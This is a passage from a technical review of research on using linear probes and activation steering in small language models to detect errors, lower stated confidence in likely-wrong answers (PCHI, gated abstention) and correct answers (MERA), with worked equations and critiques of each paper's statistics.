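*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result in models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. None of seven methods for choosing a direction consistently improved success on new questions. One small trained component earned a higher reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) also reports errors on medical exam questions that researchers could detect but could not correct with a fixed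 edit.

### Why detection may not lead to correction

The best direction for reading a property can differ from the best direction for changing it, for a reason that a two-number activation can illustrate. Suppose the first number is on average 1 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, while the second has the same average for both. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The second number contains no information about correctness by itself, but it lets a probe cancel the variation that the two share. The best linear probe has the weights

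$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.3 \\ -4.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both groups follow bell curves, using the second number raises AUROC from 76% to 95%. But steering along these weights would raise the first number and lower the second by almost as much. Correct answers don't have a lower second number, and the two numbers rarely move in opposite directions, so the edit would create an activation unlike those the model normally produces.

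Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a probe of this kind and the difference in averages. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

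Failed steering with a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that no direction would work. *Hidden Error Awareness* may also have edited a direction other than the one its probe reads. Its simplified published code fits the probe to activations rescaled to a common spread but subtracts the resulting direction from the original activations, and the full experiment may have done the same. But a poor choice of direction can't explain every failure, since Nwadike and colleagues also tried the difference in averages and had no more success.

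A model may also lack the correct answer. This is plausible for GPT-2 Small on trivia, but less so for the mathematics problems, where 12 attempts nearly always included a correct one. On at least 28 of every 100 problems, the 3B model's single default attempt failed but at least one of the 12 attempts was correct. The model may have reached the right answer only by taking a different first step, so the activations of the failed attempt may not have represented it.

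Many of the edits may have been in the wrong place. Roy and colleagues steered just before the answer began, and suggest that one- or two-token answers gave the edit too little time to take effect. Small differences in position can matter. In the experiments on stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break after an answer worked, but steering one token later had no effect.

The strength of an edit is just as hard to get right. The average activation length in Zolfaghari's models ranged from 29 to 126, so the same vector could be a large change in one model and a small one in another. In an earlier pilot with a fixed strength, two of the seven runs showed exactly zero effect, and this disappeared once the strength was scaled to each model. A similar problem could explain some of the zeros in Roy and colleagues' results. Zolfaghari's main test included no strengths between no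 edit and an edit as long as the activation. Nwadike and colleagues compared strengths on only 16 puzzles at a time, about five of which the model would have got wrong, so they could easily have missed a useful setting.

Several simple edits did not produce reliable gains in these experiments, which mostly used small models and small sets of questions. These results do not prove that error signals have no causal role.

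### Why lowering confidence takes less information

Correcting an answer with a single vector is difficult partly because each question needs a different answer. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the activations after the last layer. The model multiplies these by a matrix $W$ to get its logits, so if we ignore a rescaling step that most models include, the new logits are

$$z' = W(h + \lambda v) = z + \lambda W v$$

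The change in the logits, $\lambda W v$, is the same for every question. To correct "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, it would have to raise the logit for "Canberra", and to correct "Istanbul" as the capital of Turkey, it would have to raise the logit for "Ankara". A vector that did both would also raise the logits for those two cities on every other question.

An edit in an earlier layer can affect different answers differently, because later layers combine it with information from the question. A vector that made the model favour the seat of government over the most famous city might correct both answers about capitals, but it would not help with a multiplication error. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* therefore proposes looking for representations of particular errors and their repairs, rather than one direction for correctness.

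Stated confidence is much easier to edit. The model expresses it with the same words, such as "yes" and "no", whatever the question, so one vector can lower confidence in any answer. To lower confidence in "Sydney" as Australia's capital, the edit needs only a detector that flags the answer as doubtful, not the correct answer, "Canberra". The detector has to separate confident errors from confident correct answers, rather than hard questions from easy ones.

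Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on PopQA supports the distinction between the two aims. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions each and collected a default answer and five random samples for each question. They also steered each model along a direction for "unknown". They called an error uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and the wrong default answer appeared in at most two of the five samples. They called an error confident if the wrong default answer appeared in at least four of the five.

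Steering raised the share of uncertain errors that became "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points. It rarely corrected an answer, even when one of the sampled answers had been right, partly because the vector pushed the models towards saying "I don't know". Still, the result shows that an edit can remove a wrong answer without being able to supply the right one.

The same edit raised abstention on confident errors by only 2 to 5 points. These errors most need correcting, but the edit mostly failed even at the easier aim of getting the model to abstain. When Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to decide which questions to steer, it protected correct answers but passed their test only in Qwen. The test, which they had set in advance, required keeping at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers to "I don't know".

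## How can an edit lower confidence only where an answer is probably wrong?

Probe-conditioned head intervention (PCHI), which Li, Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to lower stated confidence selectively. A probe estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, and the method rescales a group of attention heads only if that estimate reaches 0.5.

In the experiments, the model responds in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. It writes its reasoning, then its answer, then "yes" or "no" in a field named `is_confident`. The six tokens between the answer and the confidence value spell out the field's name and the punctuation around it. They are the same in every response, so the software can insert them instead of having the model generate them. At the sixth token, the model computes whether to write "yes" or "no".

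### How the probe controls the edit

Each of the six tokens has its own probe. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the probes only on answers that the model had marked "yes", to separate the wrong ones from the correct ones. Each probe weights every number in the activation by the difference between its average in the two groups, divided by its variance within the groups, and ignores correlations between the numbers. A calibration step then turns the weighted sum into a probability $p$ that the answer is wrong.

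The probability determines the strength $s$ of the edit:

$$s = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The method then multiplies the output $z$ of each selected attention head by a number that depends on $s$ and on the head's own coefficient $g$:

$$z' = (1 + (g - 1)s)\,z$$

For a head with $g = 0.2$, the results are:

| Probe's estimate | $s$ | Multiplier | Output removed |
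|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$ | 72% |

The edit starts abruptly, leaving the head unchanged at an estimate of 0.49 but removing 40% of its output at 0.50. A coefficient above 1 amplifies the head instead. For example, the multiplier is 1.45 when $g = 1.5$ and $s = 0.9$.

When $s$ is 0, every multiplier is 1 and the model computes exactly what it would without the edit. If the method edits only one token, a correct answer can therefore lose its "yes" only when the probe wrongly flags it. With a fixed edit, a correct answer can lose its "yes" even if the probe would not have flagged it.

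The probe has to act before the model writes "yes" or "no", so it also scores answers that the model is about to mark "no". The probe's training data did not include such answers. This hardly matters for Qwen3-4B, which rarely writes "no", but it could matter for a model that writes "no" more often. The method is also not designed to raise confidence in correct answers that the model gives low confidence.

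### Why the edit comes after the answer and after the probe

Waiting until the answer is complete prevents the edit from changing it and gives the probe a complete solution to judge. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* instead used a probe to control steering during the reasoning, on medical exam questions. The probe estimated the chance of a correct answer at below 50% for more than 93% of the intermediate tokens, so steering was on almost all the time. On 300 questions, the simplest version fixed 37 wrong answers and broke 46 correct ones. Steering only when the estimated chance was below 30% still affected 61% of tokens, and it fixed 35 answers and broke 31, which is no clear gain.

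The method also edits only layers after the one the probe reads. An earlier edit would change the activations that the probe reads, so its inputs would no longer resemble its training data. In Qwen3-4B the probe reads layer 18 and the edit changes heads in layers 19 to 22. In Gemma3-4B the probe reads layer 16 and the edit covers layers 17 to 20. The researchers chose a probe layer near the middle because probes in the earliest layers did little better than chance, and a probe near the end would leave few layers to edit.

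This arrangement still works when the method edits several tokens in a row. In Qwen, a change to a head in layer 19 at the first token can affect the second token only from layer 20 onwards. The second token's probe reads layer 18, so the first edit does not change its estimate.

### Training the coefficients

Training adjusts only the coefficients, one for each head in the four edited layers, and leaves the model and the probes unchanged. Qwen has 128 coefficients and Gemma has 32, all starting at 1.

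The training objective uses the gap $\Delta$ between the logits for "yes" and "no", which is positive when the model favours "yes". (Where several tokens could spell the same word, the calculation combines them.) If $\Delta'$ is the gap after the edit, training minimizes

$$\underset{\text{wrong}}{\text{mean}}\,\max(0,\ \Delta' - m) \;+\; \underset{\text{correct}}{\text{mean}}\,\max(0,\ 0.7\Delta - \Delta') \;+\; 0.05 \sum_h |g_h - 1|$$

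where both averages cover only answers that the unedited model marked "yes".

The first term pushes the gap on wrong answers below a target $m$. Suppose $m = 0$ and a wrong answer starts with a gap of 4. The penalty is 1.5 if the edit reduces the gap to 1.5, and zero if the gap becomes negative. The second term protects correct answers by penalizing large drops in their gaps. If a correct answer starts with a gap of 4, the gap can fall to 2.8 without penalty, but a fall to 2 adds a penalty of 0.8.

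The third term keeps coefficients close to 1 unless changing them helps. Setting a head's coefficient to 0.2 adds $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$ to this term, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the other two terms by more than that. For the edit at Qwen's sixth token, 35 of the 128 coefficients ended up more than 0.5 away from 1. Most heads therefore stay fairly close to normal, but the edit is not limited to a few of them.

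Each average is taken within its own group, so the wrong answers as a group count as much as the correct ones, although there are far fewer of them. If about 78% of Qwen's confident answers are correct, as its calibration error suggests, each wrong answer counts about 3.5 times as much as a correct one. Giving the second term more weight would probably make the edit more cautious, but Li, Zhang and colleagues do not report trying this.

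Training also differs slightly from use, because it sets $s = p$ without a threshold. An answer with an estimate of 0.3 gets a weak edit during training but none in use. Training leaves out the threshold because it would block necessary feedback from answers that fall below it.

### Results at the last token before "yes" or "no"

The researchers took 5,000 problems for training and another 5,000 for validation from OpenMathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems. Each model solved every problem once, always choosing the most probable next token. The edit at the sixth token gave these results on the validation problems:

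| | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Correct answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no edit | 21.9 | 66.5% | | |
| Qwen3-4B, PCHI | 11.7 | 90.3% | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma3-4B, no edit | 26.3 | 76.8% | | |
| Gemma3-4B, PCHI | 16.9 | 81.7% | 52.5% | 11.6% |

ECE (in points) and AUROC both use the probability of "yes" as the confidence. The last two columns show the correction and damage rates for answers originally marked "yes".

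On Qwen, the edited confidence separates wrong answers from correct ones far better than the unedited confidence did, with AUROC rising by 24 points. Lowering confidence without regard to correctness could also have reduced ECE, but it would not have raised AUROC by that much. Some of the AUROC gain must come from the probe, since the edit feeds the probe's estimate into the confidence value.

Li, Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the probe flagged an answer. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) recommends always reporting this rate for gated methods. It tested three such methods for agents, and they never replaced an answer in 60 decisions on school arithmetic. PCHI's gate evidently does act, since the results imply that in Qwen the probe flagged at least 82.2% of the confident wrong answers and at least 10.8% of the confident correct ones.

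The actual figures could be much higher, which would change how to interpret the damage. If the probe flagged 11% of the correct answers and the edit changed nearly all of them to "no", the remedy is a better probe. If the probe flagged 30% and the edit changed about a third of them, a gentler edit might help, and another 19% of the correct answers would have been edited without being counted as damaged.

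### Spreading the edit over earlier tokens

The researchers tested whether the edit works before the last moment by applying it at each of the first five tokens separately, then at all five together.

| Tokens edited | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: correction | Qwen: damage | Gemma: correction | Gemma: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 66.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 21.9 | 69.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
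| 3 | 22.7 | 38.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 15.1 | 88.1% | 35.3% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 86.9% | 80.1% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 to 5 together | 9.2 | 91.1% | 63.3% | 5.1% | 9.5% | 0.7% |

In Qwen, the joint edit corrects fewer errors than an edit at the fifth token alone, but it does half as much damage. This may be because it pools five estimates. It changes only the tokens whose probes flag the answer, so an answer that only one probe flags is edited at only one token. The joint edit also uses the same coefficients for all five tokens, so training could not adapt them to the most effective position.

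The table below shows what this difference means for a user, applying the published rates to 1,000 answers marked "yes" and again assuming that 78% of them are correct.

| | No edit | Edit at token 6 | Joint edit of tokens 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, still "yes" | 780 | 696 | 740 |
| Wrong, still "yes" | 220 | 39 | 81 |
| Correct, now "no" | 0 | 84 | 40 |
| Wrong, now "no" | 0 | 181 | 139 |
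| Share of "yes" answers that are correct | 78% | 95% | 90% |
| Share of "no" answers that are wrong | | 68% | 78% |

The edit at the last token makes a "yes" more trustworthy, so a user who acts on every "yes" without checking would prefer it. The joint edit makes a "no" more trustworthy, so a user who has to recheck every "no" by hand would waste less time with it.

Most of the joint edit's advantage in ECE probably comes from giving more answers intermediate probabilities, rather than from putting more answers in the right category. The published ECE is 11.7 points for the last-token edit and 9.2 for the joint edit. If every confidence were exactly 0 or 1, ECE would equal the share of answers that are wrong but marked "yes" or correct but marked "no", and the two edits would score nearly the same, at 12.3 and 12.1 points. The intermediate probabilities help a user who can read them, but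 not one who sees only "yes" or "no".

### Why the edit is weaker on Gemma

Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute Gemma's weaker results to its probes, which separated wrong answers from correct ones less well at nearly every token and layer. They measured this separation on the training problems, so both models' probes may look better than they are. Gemma also has only a quarter as many coefficients, but this can't be the main reason edits at the earlier tokens fail, because the same number corrected 52.5% of the errors at the last token.

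Another possible reason is that the model's confidence depends little on activations at the earlier tokens. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* ran steering experiments on the much larger Gemma 3 27B and found that only certain positions affected stated confidence. If Gemma3-4B computes confidence in a similar way, an edit at tokens 1 to 5 might change activations that barely affect the last token.

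Even so, the joint edit on Gemma has an AUROC of 82.1%, slightly above the 81.7% for the last-token edit, and a damage rate of only 0.7%, compared with 11.6%. It improves the ranking of answers but switches few of them between "yes" and "no". Someone who can see the probability of "yes" could set a stricter cutoff and perhaps identify many more errors, but the cutoff would need testing on new problems.

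### How confidence can get worse without any answer changing

On Qwen, the edit at token 3 corrected no errors and damaged no correct answers, but it lowered AUROC from 66.5% to 38.2%. A random correct answer usually had higher confidence than a random wrong one before the edit, but usually had lower confidence afterwards.

Suppose the model gives every correct answer a 98% probability of "yes" and every wrong answer 97%. If an edit raises the wrong answers to 99%, the ranking reverses completely, but the confidence field still reads "yes" for every answer, so a person who saw only that field would notice no difference. Someone who used the probabilities to pick the least certain tenth of answers for checking would now find fewer errors than by picking at random.

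ECE rose from 21.9 to 22.7 points, which suggests that average confidence increased slightly. An edit that raised confidence instead of lowering it would explain both changes. The gate acts mainly on answers that the probe flags as wrong, so confidence would rise most on those answers.

The researchers point out that token 3 is a fragment of the field's name, "_conf", and that its probe is weaker than the probes for the tokens on either side. That would explain why editing token 3 fixes nothing, but not why it reverses the ranking. The joint edit also includes token 3, and the researchers do not report a version without it.

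Reporting the distribution of changes in the gap separately for correct and wrong answers would reveal such harm, but the paper plots only the average gap during training. For correct answers, this average falls modestly and stays on the "yes" side.

### Restricting what the later layers can read

An edit at an early token can affect the confidence value only if later tokens attend to the edited activations. Attention divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens attended to, so a long problem and solution may leave little weight for the edited token. To test this, the researchers added a mask after the probe layer that let the six template tokens attend only to each other and to selected parts of the earlier text.

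| Text visible to Qwen after layer 18 | Token 1: correction | Token 1: damage | Token 2: correction | Token 2: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Problem only | 70.2% | 11.1% | 80.6% | 11.0% |
| Reasoning only | 28.7% | 5.4% | 66.0% | 9.6% |
| Answer only | 17.6% | 3.4% | 33.0% | 7.7% |
| Reasoning and answer | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 8.1% |

Hiding the reasoning and the answer makes the edit effective at two positions where it was nearly useless. The mask, which leaves only the problem visible, does not produce this effect alone. Without any change to the heads, it corrected 1.0% of the errors, damaged 0.1% of the correct answers and lowered AUROC to 62.0%. At token 3, the edit still corrected only 0.9% of the errors with the mask. The coefficients there stayed close to 1, so training apparently produced no useful change.

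The results only partly fit the idea that other text competes for attention. At token 1, the edit works to some extent when the model can attend to only the reasoning or only the answer, but almost stops working when it can attend to both. The answers in these problems are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so hiding them should free little attention. Some of the variation may come from training the coefficients separately for each setting.

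A mask also makes the method less selective in principle. The researchers do not describe any gate for it, so it seems to apply to every response, including those the probe classifies as correct. In Qwen, the best masked edit did about as well as the unmasked edit at the last token.

In Gemma, hiding everything except the answer raised the joint edit's correction rate from 9.5% to 40.4% and its damage rate from 0.7% to 6.1%. But the researchers tested the mask on its own only in Qwen, and only with the problem visible. Part of Gemma's improvement could therefore come from the mask. The most effective view also differs between the models, so anyone using the method would have to search for it again.

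### A weak steering baseline

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared PCHI with ordinary steering. They took the average difference between activations for wrong answers marked "yes" and wrong answers marked "no", then added this direction at the probe layer with strengths from 1 to 8. At the last token, the best strength corrected 0.1% of Qwen's errors and 0.5% of Gemma's, with no damage in either model. They conclude that a generic shift in the activations does not explain PCHI's success.

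A baseline that changes almost nothing is weak support for that conclusion, because steering can change stated confidence substantially. Miao and Ungar lowered the average confidence of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 88.4% to 38.6% with a vector three-quarters as long as the average activation. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports shifts of more than two points on a 0-to-9 scale in 32-billion-parameter models. When Zhao and colleagues increased the steering strength from low values, calibration improved at first, then levelled off or worsened in most cases.

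The baseline's vector may have been too short. Its length was between 1 and 8, regardless of the size of the activations. In the models that Zolfaghari measured, a vector of length 8 would be only 6% to 28% as long as the average activation. Its direction may also have been imprecise. Qwen marked only about 125 of its 5,000 validation answers (2.5%) "no". If the training problems were similar, the average for wrong answers marked "no" came from even fewer examples.

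A stronger steering vector would still not make the comparison fair, because the baseline apparently has no gate. PCHI uses a probe to select which answers to edit, and trained coefficients to rescale heads over four layers. The paper does not include two tests that would help separate the effects of these differences. Adding the same gate to a well-tuned steering vector would show whether rescaling the heads has any advantage, and applying PCHI's trained coefficients to every answer would show how much of its selectivity comes from the gate.

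### How far the results can be generalized

Sampling error in the choice of problems is a minor concern. With roughly 1,070 wrong and 3,800 correct answers marked "yes", the margin of error at Qwen's last token is about 2 points for the correction rate and 1 point for the damage rate. Results may vary more between training runs, and all of these come from one random seed. Nam and colleagues, whose work on gating heads inspired part of PCHI, found that the heads their procedure selected varied considerably across ten seeds.

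Both models have only about 4 billion parameters, and the only task is mathematics with a fixed format and a yes-or-no field. Training and validation problems come from the same collection, so the probe could rely on signs of difficulty specific to these problems, as the mathematics probes in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* may have done. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested other tasks, free-form expressions of confidence or scales with more levels. No other group appears to have replicated the method.

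Such an edit also depends on knowing where the statement of confidence begins in the output. In free text, a model might write "I think the answer is probably 12", with no fixed span separating the answer from the doubt. An edit that changed "probably" could then also change the number.

### Other edits that depend on the input

Before PCHI, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had already used steering to make a model's wording match its uncertainty. They measured that uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question and checking how much their meanings differed. Another language model rated the doubt expressed in each reply from 0 to 1. These are averages over three sets of short factual questions:

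| | Doubt in incorrect answers | Doubt in correct answers | Correct answers, share of all questions | Refusals, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.17 → 0.20 | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |

This edit adds doubt mainly to incorrect answers, so it is also selective, and it works in free text. But it can change the answer as well as the wording. The number of correct answers fell by about 4% in both models. That is a net figure, so the damage rate is at least as high.

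Miao and Ungar adjust the steering strength for each question instead of switching it on or off. Before the model answers, a probe predicts how often the model would get the question right. They also measure how much average confidence changes at each steering strength, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. For a new question, they look up the strength that should make the model's confidence match the predicted accuracy, and apply it while the model rates its confidence in a separate run.

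The edit can raise confidence as well as lower it. On competition mathematics, expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. These are reductions by factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4, a wider range than the "4–7×" in the paper's summary.

The figures are not directly comparable with PCHI's. Miao and Ungar compare the average confidence from 50 ratings of a question with the model's accuracy over 50 attempts at it. By this measure, a question the model gets right half the time should receive 50% confidence, whichever answer the user sees. PCHI's probe reads the activations after a particular answer, so it could in principle give different estimates for a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem.

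The later method by Ren and colleagues has no gate and changes answer probability rather than stated confidence. The closest later experiment is Sadeghi and Becker's gated steering, which makes a model say "I don't know" instead of lowering the confidence attached to an answer. They also made a comparison that is missing for PCHI, between gated steering and ungated steering weakened until it lost the same number of correct answers. They set the gate's threshold at the 90th percentile of the probe's scores for questions the model had answered correctly, so the gate flags about one in ten of those questions.

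| | Correct answers lost, full-strength steering | Correct answers lost, with the gate | Uncertain errors removed, with the gate | Uncertain errors removed, ungated at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7% | 2% | 29 points | 25 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 0.8% | 25 points | 12 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.8% | 0.6% | 17 points | 15 points |

The first two columns give the increase in "I don't know" on questions the model had answered correctly, and the last two give the increase on uncertain errors. For the same increase on correctly answered questions, the gated edit removes more errors in all three models, but the difference is large only in Qwen. In Gemma, the full-strength edit lost five correct answers out of 644 and the gated one lost four, so a gate could prevent very few losses.

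Sadeghi and Becker also tried a gate that uses how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer, instead of the model's activations. In LLaMA, this gate kept 90% of the gain on uncertain errors with 46% of the loss in correct answers, which met the standard that the probe had missed. It did not meet that standard in the other two models.

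## How can wrong answers be changed while correct ones stand?

PCHI lowers a model's confidence in an answer, and Sadeghi and Becker's gated steering withdraws the answer. Other researchers want the model to replace a wrong answer with a correct one. Adding a probe's direction at a fixed strength has mostly failed to do this, so several newer methods also control when an edit acts and how strong it is.

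### The smallest edit that satisfies the probe

MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which Hedström and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, sets the strength of each edit from the estimate of a probe, a linear regression that predicts the model's error on a question. The error is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct option. The probe's estimate is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ holds the probe's weights.

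If the estimate is at or below a threshold $\alpha$, MERA leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change $v$ that brings the estimate down to the threshold:

$$\min_v \|v\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (h + v) \le \alpha$$

Only the part of $v$ that lies along $w$ affects the estimate. Any other part would make the change larger without lowering the predicted error, so the best $v$ is a multiple of $w$. Writing $v = cw$ and setting the new estimate equal to $\alpha$ gives

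$$w \cdot h + c\,\|w\|^2 = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{\alpha - w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Suppose $w = (3, 4)$, $h = (0.1, 0.1)$ and the threshold is $\alpha = 0.4$. The predicted error is $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$, which is above the threshold. Since $\|w\|^2 = 25$, the multiplier is $(0.4 - 0.7)/25 = -0.012$, and the change is $(-0.036, -0.048)$. The new activation is $(0.064, 0.052)$, with a predicted error of exactly 0.4. If the original predicted error had been 0.5, the change would have been a third as large. PCHI's edit, by contrast, starts abruptly at its threshold.

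The paper also writes the result as a steering strength, $\max(0, (\alpha - w \cdot h)/\|w\|^2)$, which appears to be a misprint. In the example, this formula gives $\max(0, -0.012) = 0$, so it would leave the suspected error uncorrected. At a predicted error of 0.2, it would give a positive strength and raise the predicted error to 0.4. Replacing "max" with "min" makes the formula agree with the derivation.

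MERA trains a separate probe for each layer, on activations from the point in the response where the answer appears. It then applies the probes in every layer and at every token, including those in the question. In a model with 36 layers, such as Qwen-2.5-3B, a 100-token question involves 3,600 decisions about whether to edit. MERA makes no edits only if all 3,600 estimates stay below the threshold. An edit in one layer also changes the inputs to the probes in later layers, a problem that PCHI avoids by editing only layers after its probe.

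Using the probes at tokens they were not trained on is risky too, but Hedström and colleagues checked four random combinations of model and task and found that the probes' average error was similar at other positions. Accuracy improved less when they edited only the generated tokens or only the single best layer.

### Deciding whether to steer at all

Lowering the probe's estimate does not necessarily lower the real error rate. MERA therefore tests ten thresholds between 0 and 1 on a calibration set of questions that have known answers and were not used to train the probes. It accepts a threshold only if steering raises accuracy on these questions by more than a margin $b$, then uses the accepted threshold with the largest gain. If none qualifies, it does not steer on that task.

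The margin protects against gains that arise by chance. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. With $K$ candidate thresholds, $N$ calibration questions and an accepted risk $\delta$ of being wrong,

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Testing more thresholds increases the margin, because each threshold is another chance for a lucky result. For $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2000)/2000} \approx 0.062$, so steering would have to raise accuracy by more than 6.2 percentage points.

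The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that performance on each question lies between 0 and 1. That is true of accuracy, but the rule applies the margin to the change in accuracy. On a single question the change is +1 if steering fixes the answer, −1 if it breaks it and 0 otherwise. This range is twice as wide, so Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin twice as large. The experiments also used far fewer than 1,000 calibration questions:

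| Calibration questions | Stated margin | Margin for changes from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (example) | 6.2 points | 12.3 points |
| 250 (three of the tasks) | 12.3 points | 24.7 points |
| 210 (two sets of MMLU questions) | 13.5 points | 26.9 points |

The stated margin is therefore too small to prove the claimed guarantee. In practice, though, it is often stricter than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for every answer changing. Suppose steering fixes 20 of 250 answers and breaks two, a gain of 7.2 points. MERA would not steer, although McNemar's test gives $p \approx 0.0001$, which is convincing even after multiplying by ten for the ten thresholds.

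Hedström and colleagues suggest instead choosing the threshold on one part of the calibration set and confirming it on the rest. Splitting the set into two halves of 125 questions would raise the stated margin to 14.6 points under the same inequality, so this would help only if combined with a more precise confidence interval.

Even a valid margin would protect only average accuracy. An edit that fixed 80 of 250 answers and broke 40 would raise accuracy by 16 percentage points and pass the stated test, but a model that started with 125 correct answers would lose 32% of them. The calibration step can use other performance measures, so an engineer could weight each broken answer two or three times as heavily as a fix. The published experiments weight them equally.

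### What MERA achieved

The experiments covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models: Llama with 1 billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The five tasks were yes-or-no questions about financial headlines, spam detection, the sentiment of financial texts, and two sets of MMLU questions at high-school and professional level. The researchers read each answer in two ways, either from the probabilities at the end of the prompt or from the first valid label in the written response. This makes 60 combinations. Counted by the sign of the Steering Performance Impact score, the results in the main table are:

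| | Improved | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Spam | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| MMLU, high school | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| MMLU, professional | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 34 | 2 |

Each loss is about one question out of 210. MERA is much safer than the fixed edits in the same comparison. For example, steering with the weights of a probe trained to classify answers as right or wrong reduced accuracy to zero in several cases. But MERA improved only three of the 24 MMLU combinations. Hedström and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of the questions and the larger number of options.

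MERA's threshold also works with other steering directions. It improved 15 combinations and worsened none when the direction was the difference between average activations on high-error and low-error examples. The probe's weights did better in MERA, although Sadeghi and Becker found that probe directions are usually less suited to steering. One possible reason is that the same weights determine both the estimate and the edit, so MERA can calculate exactly how far the edit will lower the estimate.

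It is unclear whether the experiments followed the printed calibration rule. In eight of the 24 improved combinations, the gain on the test questions was smaller than the stated margin. Gains can shrink between calibration and testing, but this does not easily explain the instruction-tuned Gemma's results on sentiment. MERA steered that model even though it already answered 90.0% of the test questions correctly under one reading and 88.4% under the other. It could not have gained the required 12.3 points unless the calibration questions were harder.

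The published tables also conflict in places. For the base Gemma model on yes-or-no questions, the main table shows no effect under the second reading, while an appendix table of raw accuracy shows a 4-point loss. Two rows of baseline results are exact copies of other rows.

### Corrected answers or a different default label?

Some of MERA's largest gains may come from changing which label the model prefers, rather than from correcting individual mistakes. The third column below is calculated from the published scores, and the last column uses the published label frequencies for each dataset.

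| | Accuracy before | Accuracy with MERA | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, Qwen (instruction-tuned) | 11% | 88% | 86% |
| Yes or no, Qwen (instruction-tuned) | 33% | 68% | 68% |
| Sentiment, Gemma (base) | 12% | 55% | 55% |
| Sentiment, Qwen (instruction-tuned) | 7% | 72% | 55% |
| MMLU high school, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 20% | 46% | 31% |

In the first three rows, the steered model does about as well as a program that gives the same answer every time. On the yes-or-no questions, all six models finished between 66% and 70% under the first reading, after starting between 33% and 64%. On spam, four of the models had an accuracy of exactly 10.8% under at least one reading, which suggests that they gave every message the rarer label. An edit that switched them to the other label would greatly raise their accuracy, but it would also break every answer that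 had been right.

This can't explain the last two rows, because accuracy there rose well above the frequency of any one label. In those cases, MERA must have helped the model tell some questions apart.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a method preserved the answers that were already correct. On the spam task, the instruction-tuned Qwen started with 27 correct answers out of 250 and had about 221 after MERA was applied. MERA could have fixed 194 answers and kept all 27, a damage rate of 0%, or fixed 221 and broken all 27, a damage rate of 100%.

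Hedström and colleagues counted fixed and broken answers for each task and method. They report that MERA fixed more answers than the baselines and broke relatively few. But they averaged these counts over the six models, so the counts don't show how often MERA broke correct answers in any one model. They also ran this comparison without the calibration requirement, which made MERA less cautious than in the main results.

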